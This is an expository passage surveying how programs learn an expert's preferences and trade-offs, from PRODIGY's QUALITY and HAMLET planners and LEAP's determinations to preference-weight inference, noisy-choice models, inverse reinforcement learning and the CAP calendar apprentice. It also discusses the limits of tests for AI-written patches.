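A program could check the source code for this pattern, but only after an expert had thought to look for it. The same is true of the demands in *SWE-Gate*, which all began as code review comments. Writing such a test preserves the expert's decision for later use, but the test may be wrong for the next case, just as LEAP's NOR rule was wrong for a plain AND.

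Stricter tests also reject good work. *SWEPatchTest (2026)* examined the tests that AI agents write for themselves while fixing bugs, using 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. The setup that was best at detecting wrong patches, with a score of 88.57%, accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Tests written by experts can have the same fault. OpenAI's analysis of coding benchmarks says that tests from real pull requests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change. A patch that solves the problem differently may fail just because it uses a different function name.

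Lu and colleagues dealt with this by having a language model adapt the tests to each patch. To assess readability and design, they had a language model compare the patch with written criteria. That can extend an expert's judgement to many more patches, but somebody has to check the model's judgements against the expert's.

More tests would not fully reproduce maintainers' decisions, because maintainers also accept work that a test would reject. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the AI pull requests it examined, many of which introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches in which AI agents had tried to make programs faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine had no significant effect or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the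 tests that came with the patch also passed on the old code, so they gave no evidence of a fix. A better test would have helped these maintainers, who had probably accepted several patches for a speedup that didn't exist.

Maintainers sometimes reject a pull request for reasons that have little to do with the code. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 717 pull requests from AI agents. Of the rejected ones, 35.7% contained a clear failure by the agent and 31.2% were rejected because of constraints in the project's workflow. The researchers could find no reason in the record for the remaining 33.1%.

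Missing reasons are even more common when maintainers suspect careless use of AI. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that most patches maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output were flagged or closed without any explanation. The explanations maintainers did give ranged from a failed build to "looks AI to me". A failed build is easy to test for, but "looks AI to me" could refer to padding, an unfamiliar style or a dislike of AI contributions, so a contributor who wanted to satisfy that maintainer next time would not know what to change.

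## Explaining why a step is better when the measure is given

Mitchell and colleagues pointed out when they introduced LEAP that a preference is harder to explain than correctness. Proving that a circuit works involves only that circuit, but explaining why to choose it requires comparing it with every alternative. This is true even when the observer has an evaluation function, a formula such as a transistor count that scores a finished result on the criteria.

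In LEAP's example, one proof shows that the circuit with three NOR gates works. To explain why it is better than the AND/OR circuit, an observer also has to work out the AND/OR circuit and compare the transistor counts. The NOR circuit still isn't the best choice, because the version with a compound gate is even smaller. Finding a better circuit later would refute a claim that a circuit is the best, but it wouldn't affect the proof that the circuit works.

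The number of alternatives also grows quickly. If a circuit has 20 modules and each can be built in two ways, there are 2^20 possible circuits, a little over a million. VEXED's checker took at least five minutes after each design step on a circuit of about that size. At five minutes per circuit, checking them all would take about ten years.

Some measures make this much easier. If the cost of a circuit is the sum of the costs of its modules, and the choice for one module doesn't affect the others, an observer can compare the two versions of each module separately, which takes 40 evaluations. But choices often affect each other. For example, two modules may be able to share a gate, so that a version that costs more by itself makes the whole circuit cost less.

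Suppose a workshop has two identical machines and two jobs. A plan that sends both jobs to one machine makes the second job wait, while a plan that uses both machines doesn't. Pérez and Veloso, in *Goal Interactions and Plan Quality*, call such effects between a plan's goals "quality goal interactions". An observer can't infer the preference for using both machines from the domain theory alone, because it describes what each machine can do, and both plans get the jobs done.

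### Control rules in PRODIGY

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied this problem with PRODIGY, a planning program. A planner starts with a description of the current situation, a goal and a set of operators, which are the available actions. Each operator has effects, as well as preconditions that must be true before the action is possible. The planner looks for a sequence of operators that reaches the goal.

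Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues (1995), in *Integrating Planning and Learning*, give an example with a drill press. To make a hole in a metal part, the press must first make a small mark with a spot drill, and the mark then guides the twist drill. A correct plan is therefore to mount the part, fit the spot drill, make the mark, switch to the twist drill and drill the hole.

PRODIGY's operators correspond to VEXED's rules, but PRODIGY also has control rules, of three kinds:

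- A select rule limits the planner to certain options. If a suitable spot drill is already in the press, for instance, a select rule can make the planner use that one.
- A reject rule removes an option.
- A prefer rule puts one option ahead of another. If two parts need holes and one of them is already in the press, a prefer rule can put that part first.

A bad select or reject rule can remove every solution to a problem. A bad prefer rule only changes the order in which the planner tries its options, though this may lead it to a worse plan.

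Early learning programs for PRODIGY produced control rules that helped it find a plan faster. Alicia Pérez and Jaime Carbonell wanted rules that would help PRODIGY find a better plan, so they developed a program called QUALITY.

### How QUALITY learns from a better plan

QUALITY starts with an evaluation function that gives each operator a fixed cost and adds up the costs in a plan. The function can score only a finished plan, so it doesn't directly help a planner choosing between two operators halfway through. QUALITY's task is to turn the score into control rules that the planner can apply at that point.

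PRODIGY first makes a plan and shows it to an expert, who enters a plan intended to be better, one step at a time. If a step isn't possible yet, QUALITY shows the expert which precondition is missing. QUALITY then checks whether the finished plan reaches the goal and scores better than PRODIGY's own. If it doesn't, QUALITY prompts the expert for another plan.

Once QUALITY has a better plan, it makes PRODIGY reproduce that plan, forcing the planner to backtrack whenever it picks an option that isn't in the expert's plan. The decisions where this happens need a new control rule.

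QUALITY then builds a cost tree for each plan. The tree has the goals at the top, the operator that achieves each goal below it, and the operator's preconditions below the operator. These preconditions become subgoals with operators of their own. The cost of a goal is the cost of its operator plus the cost of all the subgoals below it. A subgoal has zero cost if it already holds, either from the start or because of a step taken for another goal.

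Veloso and colleagues illustrate this with two plans for the same pair of goals, one costing 22 and the other 11.

| Part of the plan | Cost in the worse plan | Cost in the better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1: its own operator | 2 | 2 |
| Goal 1: subgoal A | 1 | 2 |
| Goal 1: subgoal B | 12 | 0 |
| Goal 2, with all its subgoals | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 11 |

QUALITY compares the two plans' trees from the top down. Goal 2 costs the same in both plans, so the difference must come from goal 1, which costs 15 in the worse plan and 4 in the better one. Both plans use the same operator for goal 1, so QUALITY moves on to the subgoals. Subgoal B costs 12 in the worse plan but nothing in the better one, where the steps for goal 2 also achieve it. QUALITY gives this shared subgoal as the reason the better plan costs less.

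In a more realistic example, a metal part needs a spot hole and has to be cut down to a certain height. PRODIGY planned to make the hole on a drill press and then move the part to a milling machine to reduce its height. But a milling machine can also make spot holes, so the better plan uses it for both jobs and keeps the part in the same holding device and position. Both jobs share the subgoal of having the part held in the milling machine, which saves releasing the part and setting it up again.

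QUALITY learned two prefer rules from this example. Under the first, PRODIGY prefers the milling machine for a spot hole if it also has to hold the part in a milling machine for another goal. Under the second, it prefers to use the same holding device and position.

These rules include the kind of condition that LEAP's rule for the NOR circuit lacked. Comparing costs would have shown that the NOR circuit costs less than the AND/OR circuit because of the two ORs in the specification, and a rule based on that comparison could require those ORs.

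QUALITY keeps the comparison manageable by using only one alternative, PRODIGY's own plan. In Lipton's terms, this plan is the foil, and the shared set-up is a real difference between it and the expert's plan. But the explanation doesn't cover any third plan. It also leaves out subgoals that cost more in the better plan, such as subgoal A in the table, which costs 1 more. In another problem the extra cost might outweigh the saving, and the rule would still apply.

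### The test on 70 problems

Veloso and colleagues tested the rules on 70 randomly generated machining problems, in seven sets of ten. QUALITY had learned the rules from 60 other problems, 41 of which had a better plan than PRODIGY's own for it to learn from.

| Problem set | Problems improved | Cost without learned rules | Cost with learned rules | Decrease printed in the paper | Decrease calculated from the costs |
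|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 107 | 91 | 44% | 15% |
| 2 | 9 | 202 | 132 | 48% | 35% |
| 3 | 3 | 190 | 166 | 33% | 13% |
| 4 | 10 | 431 | 350 | 24% | 19% |
| 5 | 10 | 362 | 220 | 47% | 39% |
| 6 | 4 | 442 | 409 | 17% | 7% |
| 7 | 9 | 732 | 665 | 8% | 9% |
| All | 48 | 2,466 | 2,033 | not given | 18% |

The total cost fell by about 18%, much less than most of the printed percentages. The paper doesn't define those percentages. It mentions recording only the problems that improved, and leaving out the others would raise most of the figures. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the two columns still disagree in sets 4 and 5, where all ten problems improved.

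The printed figures may be averages of the percentage saved on each improved problem. A low-cost problem would then count as much as a high-cost one, so the average could be higher than the saving in total cost, as in set 5, or lower, as in set 7. This explanation would fit all seven sets, but it is a guess. The cost totals may also leave out the 22 problems that didn't improve, in which case the saving across all 70 problems was less than 18%.

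The difference affects how well the rules carry over to new kinds of problems. Veloso and colleagues say set 7 improved only slightly because, unlike sets 1 to 6, it didn't resemble the training problems. But set 6 improved even less by total cost, so unfamiliar problems are probably not the only reason for a small gain.

The same evaluation function guided the learning and scored the test, so the result is good evidence that QUALITY can turn a measure into useful control rules, but not that machinists would prefer the new plans.

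### When another goal or another cost changes the answer

QUALITY's rule for spot holes is too general. Suppose the hole in the earlier example also has to be counterbored (widened at the opening so that a bolt's head can sit inside). Only the drill press can do this, so the part now has to go on both machines, and making the spot hole on the milling machine no longer saves a set-up. But the rule still applies, because its only condition is that the part has to go on the milling machine.

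QUALITY can correct such a mistake after it receives a better plan for the new problem. It leaves the old rule unchanged and adds a more specific, higher-priority rule for parts that need a counterbore. This works for each exception that somebody finds, but QUALITY cannot list the exceptions in advance.

A rule can also become wrong when the goals stay the same but the costs change. Veloso and colleagues describe a part that needs two holes of different diameters, one on side 1 and one on side 4. The part is already in position for side 4, but the machine is holding the drill bit for side 1. The planner can begin by turning the part or by changing the bit.

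Drilling side 1 first requires repositioning the part twice and changing the bit once, while drilling side 4 first requires repositioning the part once and changing the bit twice. Both plans have the same number of steps, so we can't choose between them by plan length. The table omits the cost of drilling, which is the same for both, and uses made-up costs for the other operations.

| Order of drilling | Times the part is repositioned | Bit changes | Cost if repositioning costs 5 and a bit change 1 | Cost if repositioning costs 1 and a bit change 5 |
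|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side 1 first | 2 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Side 4 first | 1 | 2 | 7 | 11 |

Side 4 should come first in a workshop where the machine changes its own bits but a person has to reposition the part, while side 1 should come first if bit changes are more expensive. QUALITY could learn either rule, depending on which costs someone entered, and explain it equally well. Pérez (1994) says in *Learning Quality-Enhancing Control Knowledge* that what counts as "better" depends on the domain and may change over time.

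### An expert who disagrees with the measure

QUALITY explains why a plan is better by the measure it is given, which may not be the expert's. Veloso and colleagues mention that when one hole opens into another, engineers recommend drilling them in a particular order to avoid damaging the drill. Such preferences often come from experience and can differ between companies.

Suppose the evaluation function covers only set-ups and bit changes, and an engineer enters a plan that protects the drill but needs an extra set-up. The plan scores worse than PRODIGY's, so QUALITY rejects it and prompts the engineer for another. For a program designed to learn what the engineer cares about, the rejected plan would be the most useful one, because it is evidence that the evaluation function leaves something out.

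QUALITY can also give the wrong reason for a plan that it accepts. An engineer might use the milling machine for the spot hole because the drill press has been making a strange noise. This plan saves a set-up, so QUALITY would explain the plan by the shared set-up and learn the same rules as before. The saving is a justifying reason for the choice, at least by the given measure, but not the engineer's motivating reason.

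QUALITY leaves some of the expert's choices out of the comparison. When it makes PRODIGY reproduce the expert's plan, it accepts any order of steps that respects the dependencies between them, since every such order scores the same on the given measure. If the engineer chose a particular order to keep metal chips out of a finished hole, QUALITY would discard that choice before looking for an explanation.

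QUALITY can also work without an expert, by letting PRODIGY keep searching until it finds a better plan and then learning from the difference in the same way. The expert saves some searching but doesn't supply the measure.

### Comparing more alternatives

HAMLET, another learning program for PRODIGY, makes the full comparison that Mitchell and colleagues described, but only on small problems. PRODIGY finds every possible plan for a training problem, and HAMLET labels each decision with the length of the best plan that can follow from it. HAMLET learns from a decision if that decision leads to one of the best plans and differs from PRODIGY's default choice.

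In one training problem, a package and an aeroplane both have to get to another city. Flying the empty plane there would achieve one of the two goals immediately, but the plane would then have to come back for the package. HAMLET learned to load the package before moving anything. The first version of this rule applied only if the package was going to a post office. After a second example, in which the package was going to an airport, HAMLET dropped that condition. If a rule later leads to a worse plan, HAMLET adds conditions to that rule.

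Veloso and colleagues trained HAMLET on 400 delivery problems with one or two goals, from which it formed 17 rules. They then tested the rules on 500 problems with up to 50 goals. With the rules, PRODIGY failed to solve 135 problems in the time allowed, down from 218 without them. Among the problems it solved both with and without the rules, 72 plans became shorter, none became longer, and the total length fell by 6%. So comparing every plan on small problems can produce rules that help with larger ones. But the measure was the number of steps, which would be useless for the two holes above. PRODIGY also still failed on 16 of the 25 problems with 50 goals.

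Upal and Elio deal with more complicated measures in *Learning to Improve Quality of the Plans Produced by Partial Order Planners*. They point out that earlier systems, including QUALITY, assumed that an action always has the same cost. In practice, the fuel a drive uses depends on distance, and most choices involve several competing criteria. Pérez had acknowledged a related limit, that QUALITY's linear functions don't capture trade-offs between aspects of quality.

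Upal and Elio's program, PIPP, finds the exact conditions under which one plan is better than another. It represents the starting amount of each resource by a symbol, works out how much of each resource would be left after each plan, and puts the results into the evaluation function. This gives an inequality that holds whenever the first plan is better.

For example, suppose a traveller has M dollars and T minutes to get to an appointment. A taxi costs $20 and takes 10 minutes, while a bus costs $2 and takes 40. The traveller scores each option by multiplying the dollars left by the minutes left, so running out of either is very bad. The taxi is better if:

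(M − 20)(T − 10) > (M − 2)(T − 40)

Multiplying out the brackets and simplifying gives:

5M + 20 > 3T

The taxi is therefore better for anyone who has an hour to spare and starts with more than $32. If the traveller instead scored the options by adding up fixed costs, as QUALITY does, M and T would cancel out and the same option would always score best.

The inequality fully explains why one plan is better than the other by this measure, but it covers only those two plans. PIPP applies the method wherever the expert's choice differs from PIPP's own default. At each of these points, it has to finish the plan that the default would have led to, so it can compare that plan with the expert's. For a plan with 20 decisions, this means at most 20 comparison plans instead of a million, because PIPP ignores every option that neither the expert nor the default would have taken.

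### When the measure is only partly known

QUALITY and PIPP both need somebody to write down the evaluation function first. An expert may know what the cost depends on without being able to give a formula. A determination expresses this kind of partial knowledge. It states that some features fix the value of another, but not how.

Mahadevan and Tadepalli, in *Quantifying Prior Determination Knowledge Using the PAC Learning Model*, give the example that nationality determines language. This doesn't specify which language each nationality speaks, but a learner who accepts it and meets one Brazilian who speaks Portuguese can conclude that all Brazilians do. Without the determination, that conclusion would be an unjustified generalization from one person.

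Mahadevan and Tadepalli used learning theory to calculate how much a determination helps. Suppose a learner has 20 yes-or-no facts about each person and wants to predict whether the person speaks English. By a theorem of Natarajan's, the following number of random examples is enough:

(1/ε) × (D ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

Here ε is the error rate the learner will tolerate, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. D is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules still possible. With no prior knowledge, each of the 2^20 combinations of facts could go with either answer, so D is about a million. Given a determination that three particular facts fix the answer, only eight combinations matter, so D is 8.

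For an error rate of 10% and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the learner needs about 7.3 million examples without the determination and 86 with it, according to the formula. The larger number is more than the number of possible combinations, so without the determination the learner might as well memorize the answer for each one.

The benefit depends on the exact form of the determination. A weaker version might allow people of the same nationality to speak several languages as long as they have one in common, or allow a few exceptions. Mahadevan and Tadepalli found that such small changes can greatly affect how hard the rule is to learn. In an earlier paper, *On the Tractability of Learning from Incomplete Theories* (1988), they analysed five types of determination without exceptions. Only two of them allowed a program to learn the rule in a reasonable time (polynomial in the size of the problem).

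For circuits, a determination might be that the gate type, the number of inputs and the technology fix the transistor count. Given one two-input CMOS NAND gate with four transistors, a program could conclude that all such gates have four. If the determination left out the technology, the program would also predict four transistors in NMOS, where the same gate has three.

### LEAP learns to rank designs

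*An Apprentice-Based Approach to Knowledge Acquisition* (Mahadevan and colleagues, 1993) describes a later version of LEAP that used determinations to learn which method to recommend when several would work. The 1985 version alone might suggest that the program ignored preference altogether.

This version of LEAP kept an explanation-based method for learning correct ways to break up a module. It added PED, which extends explanation-based learning to domain theories that contain determinations. PED learned control rules for ranking the alternatives and extended LEAP's incomplete theory of circuit costs.

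A determination could help with ranking, as in the NOR circuit example. Suppose the domain theory includes the determination that the form of the specification and the technology fix which of two methods is better. A user working in CMOS rejects the AND/OR circuit for "(a or b) and (c or d)" and draws three NOR gates. From this one choice, a program could conclude that the NOR method is better than the AND/OR method for any AND of two ORs in CMOS. It would conclude nothing about a plain AND, which has a different form, so it would avoid the mistake that LEAP's correctness rule allows.

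The program could do this without transistor counts, but its explanation would be weaker than QUALITY's. It could predict that the user would choose the NOR method again for a specification of the same form, but it couldn't explain what made the method better. To do that, it would also have to extend its theory of cost.

A determination that leaves out something important also leads to bad rules, and this one leaves out the load on the circuit's output. If the user chose NOR gates because of a heavy load, the program would wrongly recommend them for light loads too. If the user chose them out of habit, the program would learn something false about which design is better.

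Mahadevan and colleagues tested LEAP by comparing the rules it learned with existing handwritten rules for designing Boolean circuits. LEAP learned what they call "a significant subset" of the handwritten rules, though the experiment also showed some of LEAP's limitations. This is encouraging for the original aim of saving people the work of writing rules. But because the handwritten rules were the standard, the test couldn't show whether designers would prefer LEAP's circuits to the ones those rules produce. Boolean circuits are also a fairly narrow part of chip design, since they leave out memory and most questions of timing.

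PED reduces what an expert has to write down, because listing the features that affect cost is easier than giving a formula for it. Someone still has to make that list before the program receives any of the expert's choices.

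## Inferring the trade-off from the options passed over

Experts can often list the criteria they care about without being able to quantify how much each one counts against the others. A circuit designer may know that area and power both matter, but not how much extra area a saving in power is worth. An observer can estimate these trade-off weights by comparing the options the designer chose with the ones the designer passed over.

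Utgoff and Clouse (1991), in *Two Kinds of Training Information for Evaluation Function Learning*, derived the basic rule. They describe each option by a list of numbers, its features, and assume that the evaluation function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If F(x) is the list of features for option x and W is the list of weights, the score is:

H(x) = W · F(x)

Suppose an expert can choose B, C or D and picks C. If the expert prefers higher scores, C must score higher than B:

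W · F(C) > W · F(B)

Moving everything to one side gives:

W · (F(C) − F(B)) > 0

The observer knows the features of both options, so only the weights are unknown. Passing over D gives another inequality of the same form, and a choice among n options gives n − 1 inequalities. If H is defined so that the expert prefers lower values, "greater than" becomes "less than".

The expert only has to pick C, not say how good it is. This makes the weights easier to find, since any weights that rank the options correctly will do, although many different sets of weights may do so.

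### Three circuits

Suppose a designer has three correct circuits for the same module. Each circuit's score is w times its area plus (1 − w) times its power, where w is an unknown number between 0 and 1 and a lower score is better.

| Circuit | Area | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 9 | 9 + 5w |
| B | 10 | 12 | 12 − 2w |
| C | 20 | 7 | 7 + 13w |

No circuit is better than another on both criteria, so which one has the lowest total depends on w. The designer picks A. A's total is lower than B's only if 9 + 5w < 12 − 2w, which means w < 3/7. It is lower than C's only if 9 + 5w < 7 + 13w, which means w > 1/4. The designer's w is therefore between 0.25 and about 0.43.

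The same range follows from the exchanges the designer accepted and refused. The designer accepted 4 more units of area to save 3 units of power when choosing A over B, but refused to add 6 units of area to save 2 units of power when choosing A over C. So to this designer, a unit of area is worth between a third and three quarters of a unit of power. An observer can predict that the designer would refuse to add 4 units of area to save 1 unit of power.

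The rejected circuits provide both limits only because each was better than A in some way. LEAP's user chose the NOR circuit, which beat the AND/OR circuit on both transistor count and longest path. Any positive weights would explain that choice, so it reveals much less about the trade-off.

### Learning the weights by correction

An observer can solve the inequalities by hand when there are only two criteria. For dozens, a program can start with arbitrary weights and correct them whenever a rejected option scores better than the chosen one. Utgoff and Clouse's program changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the two options' features, by just enough that the chosen option scores better by 1.

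For the three circuits, suppose the program starts with a weight of 1 for both area and power. A's weighted total is then 23 and B's is 22, but A should have the lower total. A has 4 more units of area than B and 3 fewer of power, so the program lowers the weight on area by 4 × 0.08 and raises the weight on power by 3 × 0.08. The new weights are 0.68 and 1.24. The totals are now 20.68 for A, 21.68 for B and 22.28 for C, so a single correction satisfies both inequalities. These weights represent the same trade-off as w = 0.35.

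In the 1960s, Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already learning from "book moves", the recorded choices of strong players. For each feature, Samuel counted how often a rejected move had a lower value than the chosen one (L) and how often it had a higher value (H). He then set the feature's weight to (L − H)/(L + H). This formula counts the direction of each difference but not its size. Among the three circuits, one rejected circuit has less area than A and the other has more. The same is true of power, so the formula would give both criteria a weight of zero.

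In 1989, Gerald Tesauro published comparison training, a method that taught a neural network to judge backgammon positions from pairs labeled with an expert's preference. Utgoff and Clouse needed only the difference between the two options' features, so learning from a pair was no more complex than learning from a single position.

They tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. One program learned only from an expert's choices. Another learned without an expert to predict how many moves remained, by adjusting its estimate for each position to agree with its estimates for the positions that could come next. A third used both methods.

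| | 3 disks | 4 disks | 5 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections, expert's choices only | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Corrections, predictions only | 1,308 | 10,301 | never learned the best solution |
| Corrections, both | 35 | 131 | 409 |
| Questions to the expert, choices only | 7 | 30 | 31 |
| Questions to the expert, both | 6 | 14 | 24 |

A few dozen expert choices therefore helped more than thousands of corrections made without an expert. The combined program queried the expert only when its last prediction had been poor, so it made fewer queries as it improved.

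The expert in this test was a search program that always found an optimal move, which would be hard for a person to do. But the features were imperfect, and no set of weights could make them rank every pair of positions correctly. The program that learned from choices still solved all three puzzles in the fewest moves, so a learner may be able to choose well even if its weights violate some of the inequalities.

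### When the expert is inconsistent

People sometimes make different choices from the same options. If the designer picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday, Monday's choice requires w to be less than 3/7 and Tuesday's requires it to be more, so no value of w fits both.

A noisy-choice model deals with this by treating the cheapest option as the most likely choice instead of the only possible one. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(−cost):

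P(option) = exp(−cost of the option) / sum of exp(−cost) over all options

At w = 0.3, the three circuits have these probabilities:

| Circuit | Cost | exp(−cost) relative to A | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| B | 11.4 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| C | 10.9 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The observer then looks for the value of w that makes the designer's choices most probable. After one choice of A, the best estimate is about 0.34, roughly the middle of the range the inequalities gave. After one choice of A and one of B, it is about 0.49. This is above 3/7, the value at which A and B are equally good, because the designer also passed over the large circuit C on both days.

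The noise term also makes a single choice weaker evidence about w. The inequalities rule out w = 0.5 as soon as the designer picks A. Under the noisy-choice model, a designer with w = 0.5 would still pick A 36% of the time, compared with 49% at the best estimate, so one choice hardly distinguishes the two. Ten picks of A in a row would be about 24 times more probable under the best estimate than under w = 0.5.

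These benefits depend on several assumptions, including one about the scale of the costs, which determines how reliably the expert is assumed to choose the lowest-cost option. If every cost in the table were ten times larger, the ranking would stay the same, but the probability that the expert chooses A would rise from 0.48 to 0.98. Someone has to set this scale or estimate it from repeated choices.

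The model also assumes that mistakes are random and that serious ones are rarer than minor ones. If a designer misreads the same column of a data sheet every time, the mistakes are not random, and the observer would take them for a preference.

The model also assumes, less obviously, that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Suppose we add a mirror image of C to the list, with the same area and power. The model gives the copy the same probability as C, and the probability of A falls from 0.48 to 0.36. The two versions of C now have a combined probability of 0.49, so the designer is more likely to choose one of them than A. But a designer who thought C was too big would be unlikely to change their mind because a Mirror image was added.

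### From single choices to sequences

Many expert decisions make sense only as part of a sequence. A driver avoiding stop signs may begin by turning away from the destination. That looks like a mistake if an observer compares it only with the other turns at that junction, so the observer has to compare whole routes.

Suppose the driver takes a 12-kilometre route with 2 stop signs instead of a 9-kilometre route with 6. If the driver is minimizing a cost that adds up over the journey, then:

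12 × (cost of a kilometre) + 2 × (cost of a stop sign) < 9 × (cost of a kilometre) + 6 × (cost of a stop sign)

So the driver must consider a stop sign worse than driving an extra three quarters of a kilometre. This is the same inequality as before, except that each feature is now a total for the whole route.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies this comparison to sequences of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores states or actions, and looks for a policy (a way of choosing actions) that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Stuart Russell first defined the problem formally in 1998, according to *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000.

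The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts inferring an expert's preferences with behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. Copying a driver's right turn at one junction teaches a robot nothing about junctions the driver never visited, but a robot that has inferred the driver's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through unfamiliar streets. It can also find a route that suits its own abilities, which may differ from the driver's.

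When actions have uncertain results, the observer compares averages. The feature expectation of a policy, μ(policy), is the average total of each feature when somebody follows that policy, usually with later steps counting for less. If the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features and the expert's policy is the best one, then for every other policy:

W · μ(expert) ≥ W · μ(other policy)

Setting every weight to zero also satisfies this inequality, so a method needs another rule for choosing among the weights that fit. It also can't list every alternative route, just as an observer couldn't check every version of a 20-module circuit, because there are too many.

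In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng introduced a method that builds the list of alternatives as it runs. The program starts with any policy and finds the weights, limited in size, under which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin. It then works out the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and looks for new weights under which the expert beats everything on the list. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a small margin.

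At that point, the program has found behaviour with nearly the same feature expectations as the expert's. Gammelli and colleagues show why this is enough for good performance. If the two sets of feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other, and the true list of weights has length at most 1, the total rewards also differ by no more than ε. This holds whatever the true weights are, so the program can do almost as well as the expert, by the expert's own measure, without learning those weights. The guarantee is therefore rather unsatisfying for somebody who wants to know the expert's reason.

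Maximum-margin planning (2006) develops the idea of separating the expert from the alternatives, and allows some violations but penalizes them. For the three circuits, choosing the widest margin gives w = 1/3, where B and C are both 0.67 worse than A. This is close to the noisy-choice estimate of 0.34, although the designer's choice gives no reason to think the margins should be equal.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies the noisy-choice model to whole sequences of actions. In its simplest form, where actions have predictable results, the probability of a sequence is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The method uses the most spread-out distribution whose average features match those of the expert's demonstrations, so it assumes as little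 as possible beyond the demonstrations.

The program learns by comparing the features of its predicted behaviour with those of the expert's. At w = 0.3, the noisy-choice model predicts an average area of 15.2 for the three circuits, but the designer chose one with an area of 14. The predicted average power of 8.9 is close to the chosen circuit's 9. The model therefore gives too much probability to large circuits, and the weight on area should increase. In longer problems, the program compares features over whole sequences, adjusts the weights, computes the new behaviour and repeats.

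### Inverse reinforcement learning today

Many current methods are still based on maximum entropy, according to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025). Some newer versions replace the weighted sum with a deep neural network, which can represent more complicated rewards but doesn't give an observer a short list of weights to read. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies the approach to language models to study how developers align them.

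*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses real sequences of fraudulent payments at the payment company Ant International to infer a reward function that keeps the readable weights. The experts are fraudsters, who are unlikely to explain their choices. The program represents each choice by the card, device, amount, waiting time and other details of the next payment, and records whether earlier payments succeeded.

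The reward is a weighted sum of features such as the amount and the waiting time. Some features combine an action with the result of the previous payment. For example, one feature equals 1 if the fraudster switches cards but keeps the same device just after the payment system has rejected a payment as risky. Its weight can therefore represent a preference that applies only after a rejection, which separate weights for switching cards and for rejections could not.

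The program can't list every possible payment, so it generates a limited set of candidates. It bases some on changes that fraudsters made in similar circumstances and builds others more freely. A neural network scores the candidates, and the same exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then compares its artificial payment sequences with the real ones. If real fraudsters switch cards after a rejection more often than its own sequences do, it raises the weight on that feature and retrains the network with the new reward.

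The company wanted the artificial sequences as extra training data for its fraud detectors, and they improved detection more than sequences from competing methods did. This is good evidence that the artificial sequences resemble real fraud in useful ways. It is weaker evidence that the weights describe what fraudsters want, because the program generated the list of alternatives and nobody knows which payments the fraudsters considered.

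### Predicting the choice without the trade-off

A program can also predict an expert's choices without estimating any weights. *A Personal Learning Apprentice* (Dent, Boticario and colleagues, 1992) introduced CAP, the Calendar Apprentice, which learned a person's preferences for scheduling meetings. A secretary began using it in June 1991 to manage a faculty member's calendar, which made it the first learning apprentice in routine use.

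When the secretary entered a meeting in the calendar, CAP suggested a location, duration, start time and day of the week, and the secretary could accept or change each suggestion. Every night, CAP built decision trees from the 180 most recent meetings. A decision tree predicts an answer through a series of questions, such as whether the meeting is a seminar and whether the attendees are students. CAP turned the trees into rules, added these to its existing rules and ranked all the rules by past performance.

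CAP learned by induction, generalizing from patterns in past meetings. Unlike LEAP, it could not prove that a suggestion was right, but proof was hardly necessary, since no domain theory could prove that a meeting should last 30 minutes. In early experiments on two of the four predictions, its rules did about as well as handwritten ones.

Tom Mitchell, a co-author of the LEAP paper, was one of CAP's users, and he and his colleagues published a longer account of the program in 1994. Blum (1997), in *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, compared CAP's accuracy with that of Winnow, a simpler method, using 1,685 of Mitchell's meetings and 554 of another user's.

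| Prediction | CAP, Mitchell | Winnow, Mitchell | CAP, second user | Winnow, second user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 64% | 75% | 33% | 71% |
| Duration | 63% | 71% | 69% | 73% |
| Start time | 34% | 51% | 32% | 58% |
| Day of the week | 50% | 57% | 37% | 47% |
| Average | 53% | 63% | 43% | 62% |

Winnow takes a vote among thousands of small rules, each of which applies when two conditions hold, such as a meeting with graduate students. Each rule predicts whatever happened most often the last five times it applied. Rules lose influence when they make mistakes and gain it when they are right but the overall vote is wrong.

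Part of Winnow's advantage came from learning after every meeting, while CAP learned only overnight. When Blum restricted Winnow to daily updates, its averages fell to 59% and 56%, still better than CAP's. Habits also changed over time, and Winnow's accuracy in predicting the location of Mitchell's meetings dropped most sharply around the start of new semesters.

One of the rules that Winnow weighted most heavily for Mitchell's calendar set meetings with faculty members from other universities to 60 minutes. The rule predicts what Mitchell would do but not what he would give up to do it. *Calendar Assistants that Learn Preferences* describes scheduling as a compromise, in which someone may want a certain time and place but also want to move as few existing meetings as possible. To learn that trade-off, a program would have to compare the slot the user chose with the free slots the user passed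 over, and CAP's rules didn't make that comparison.

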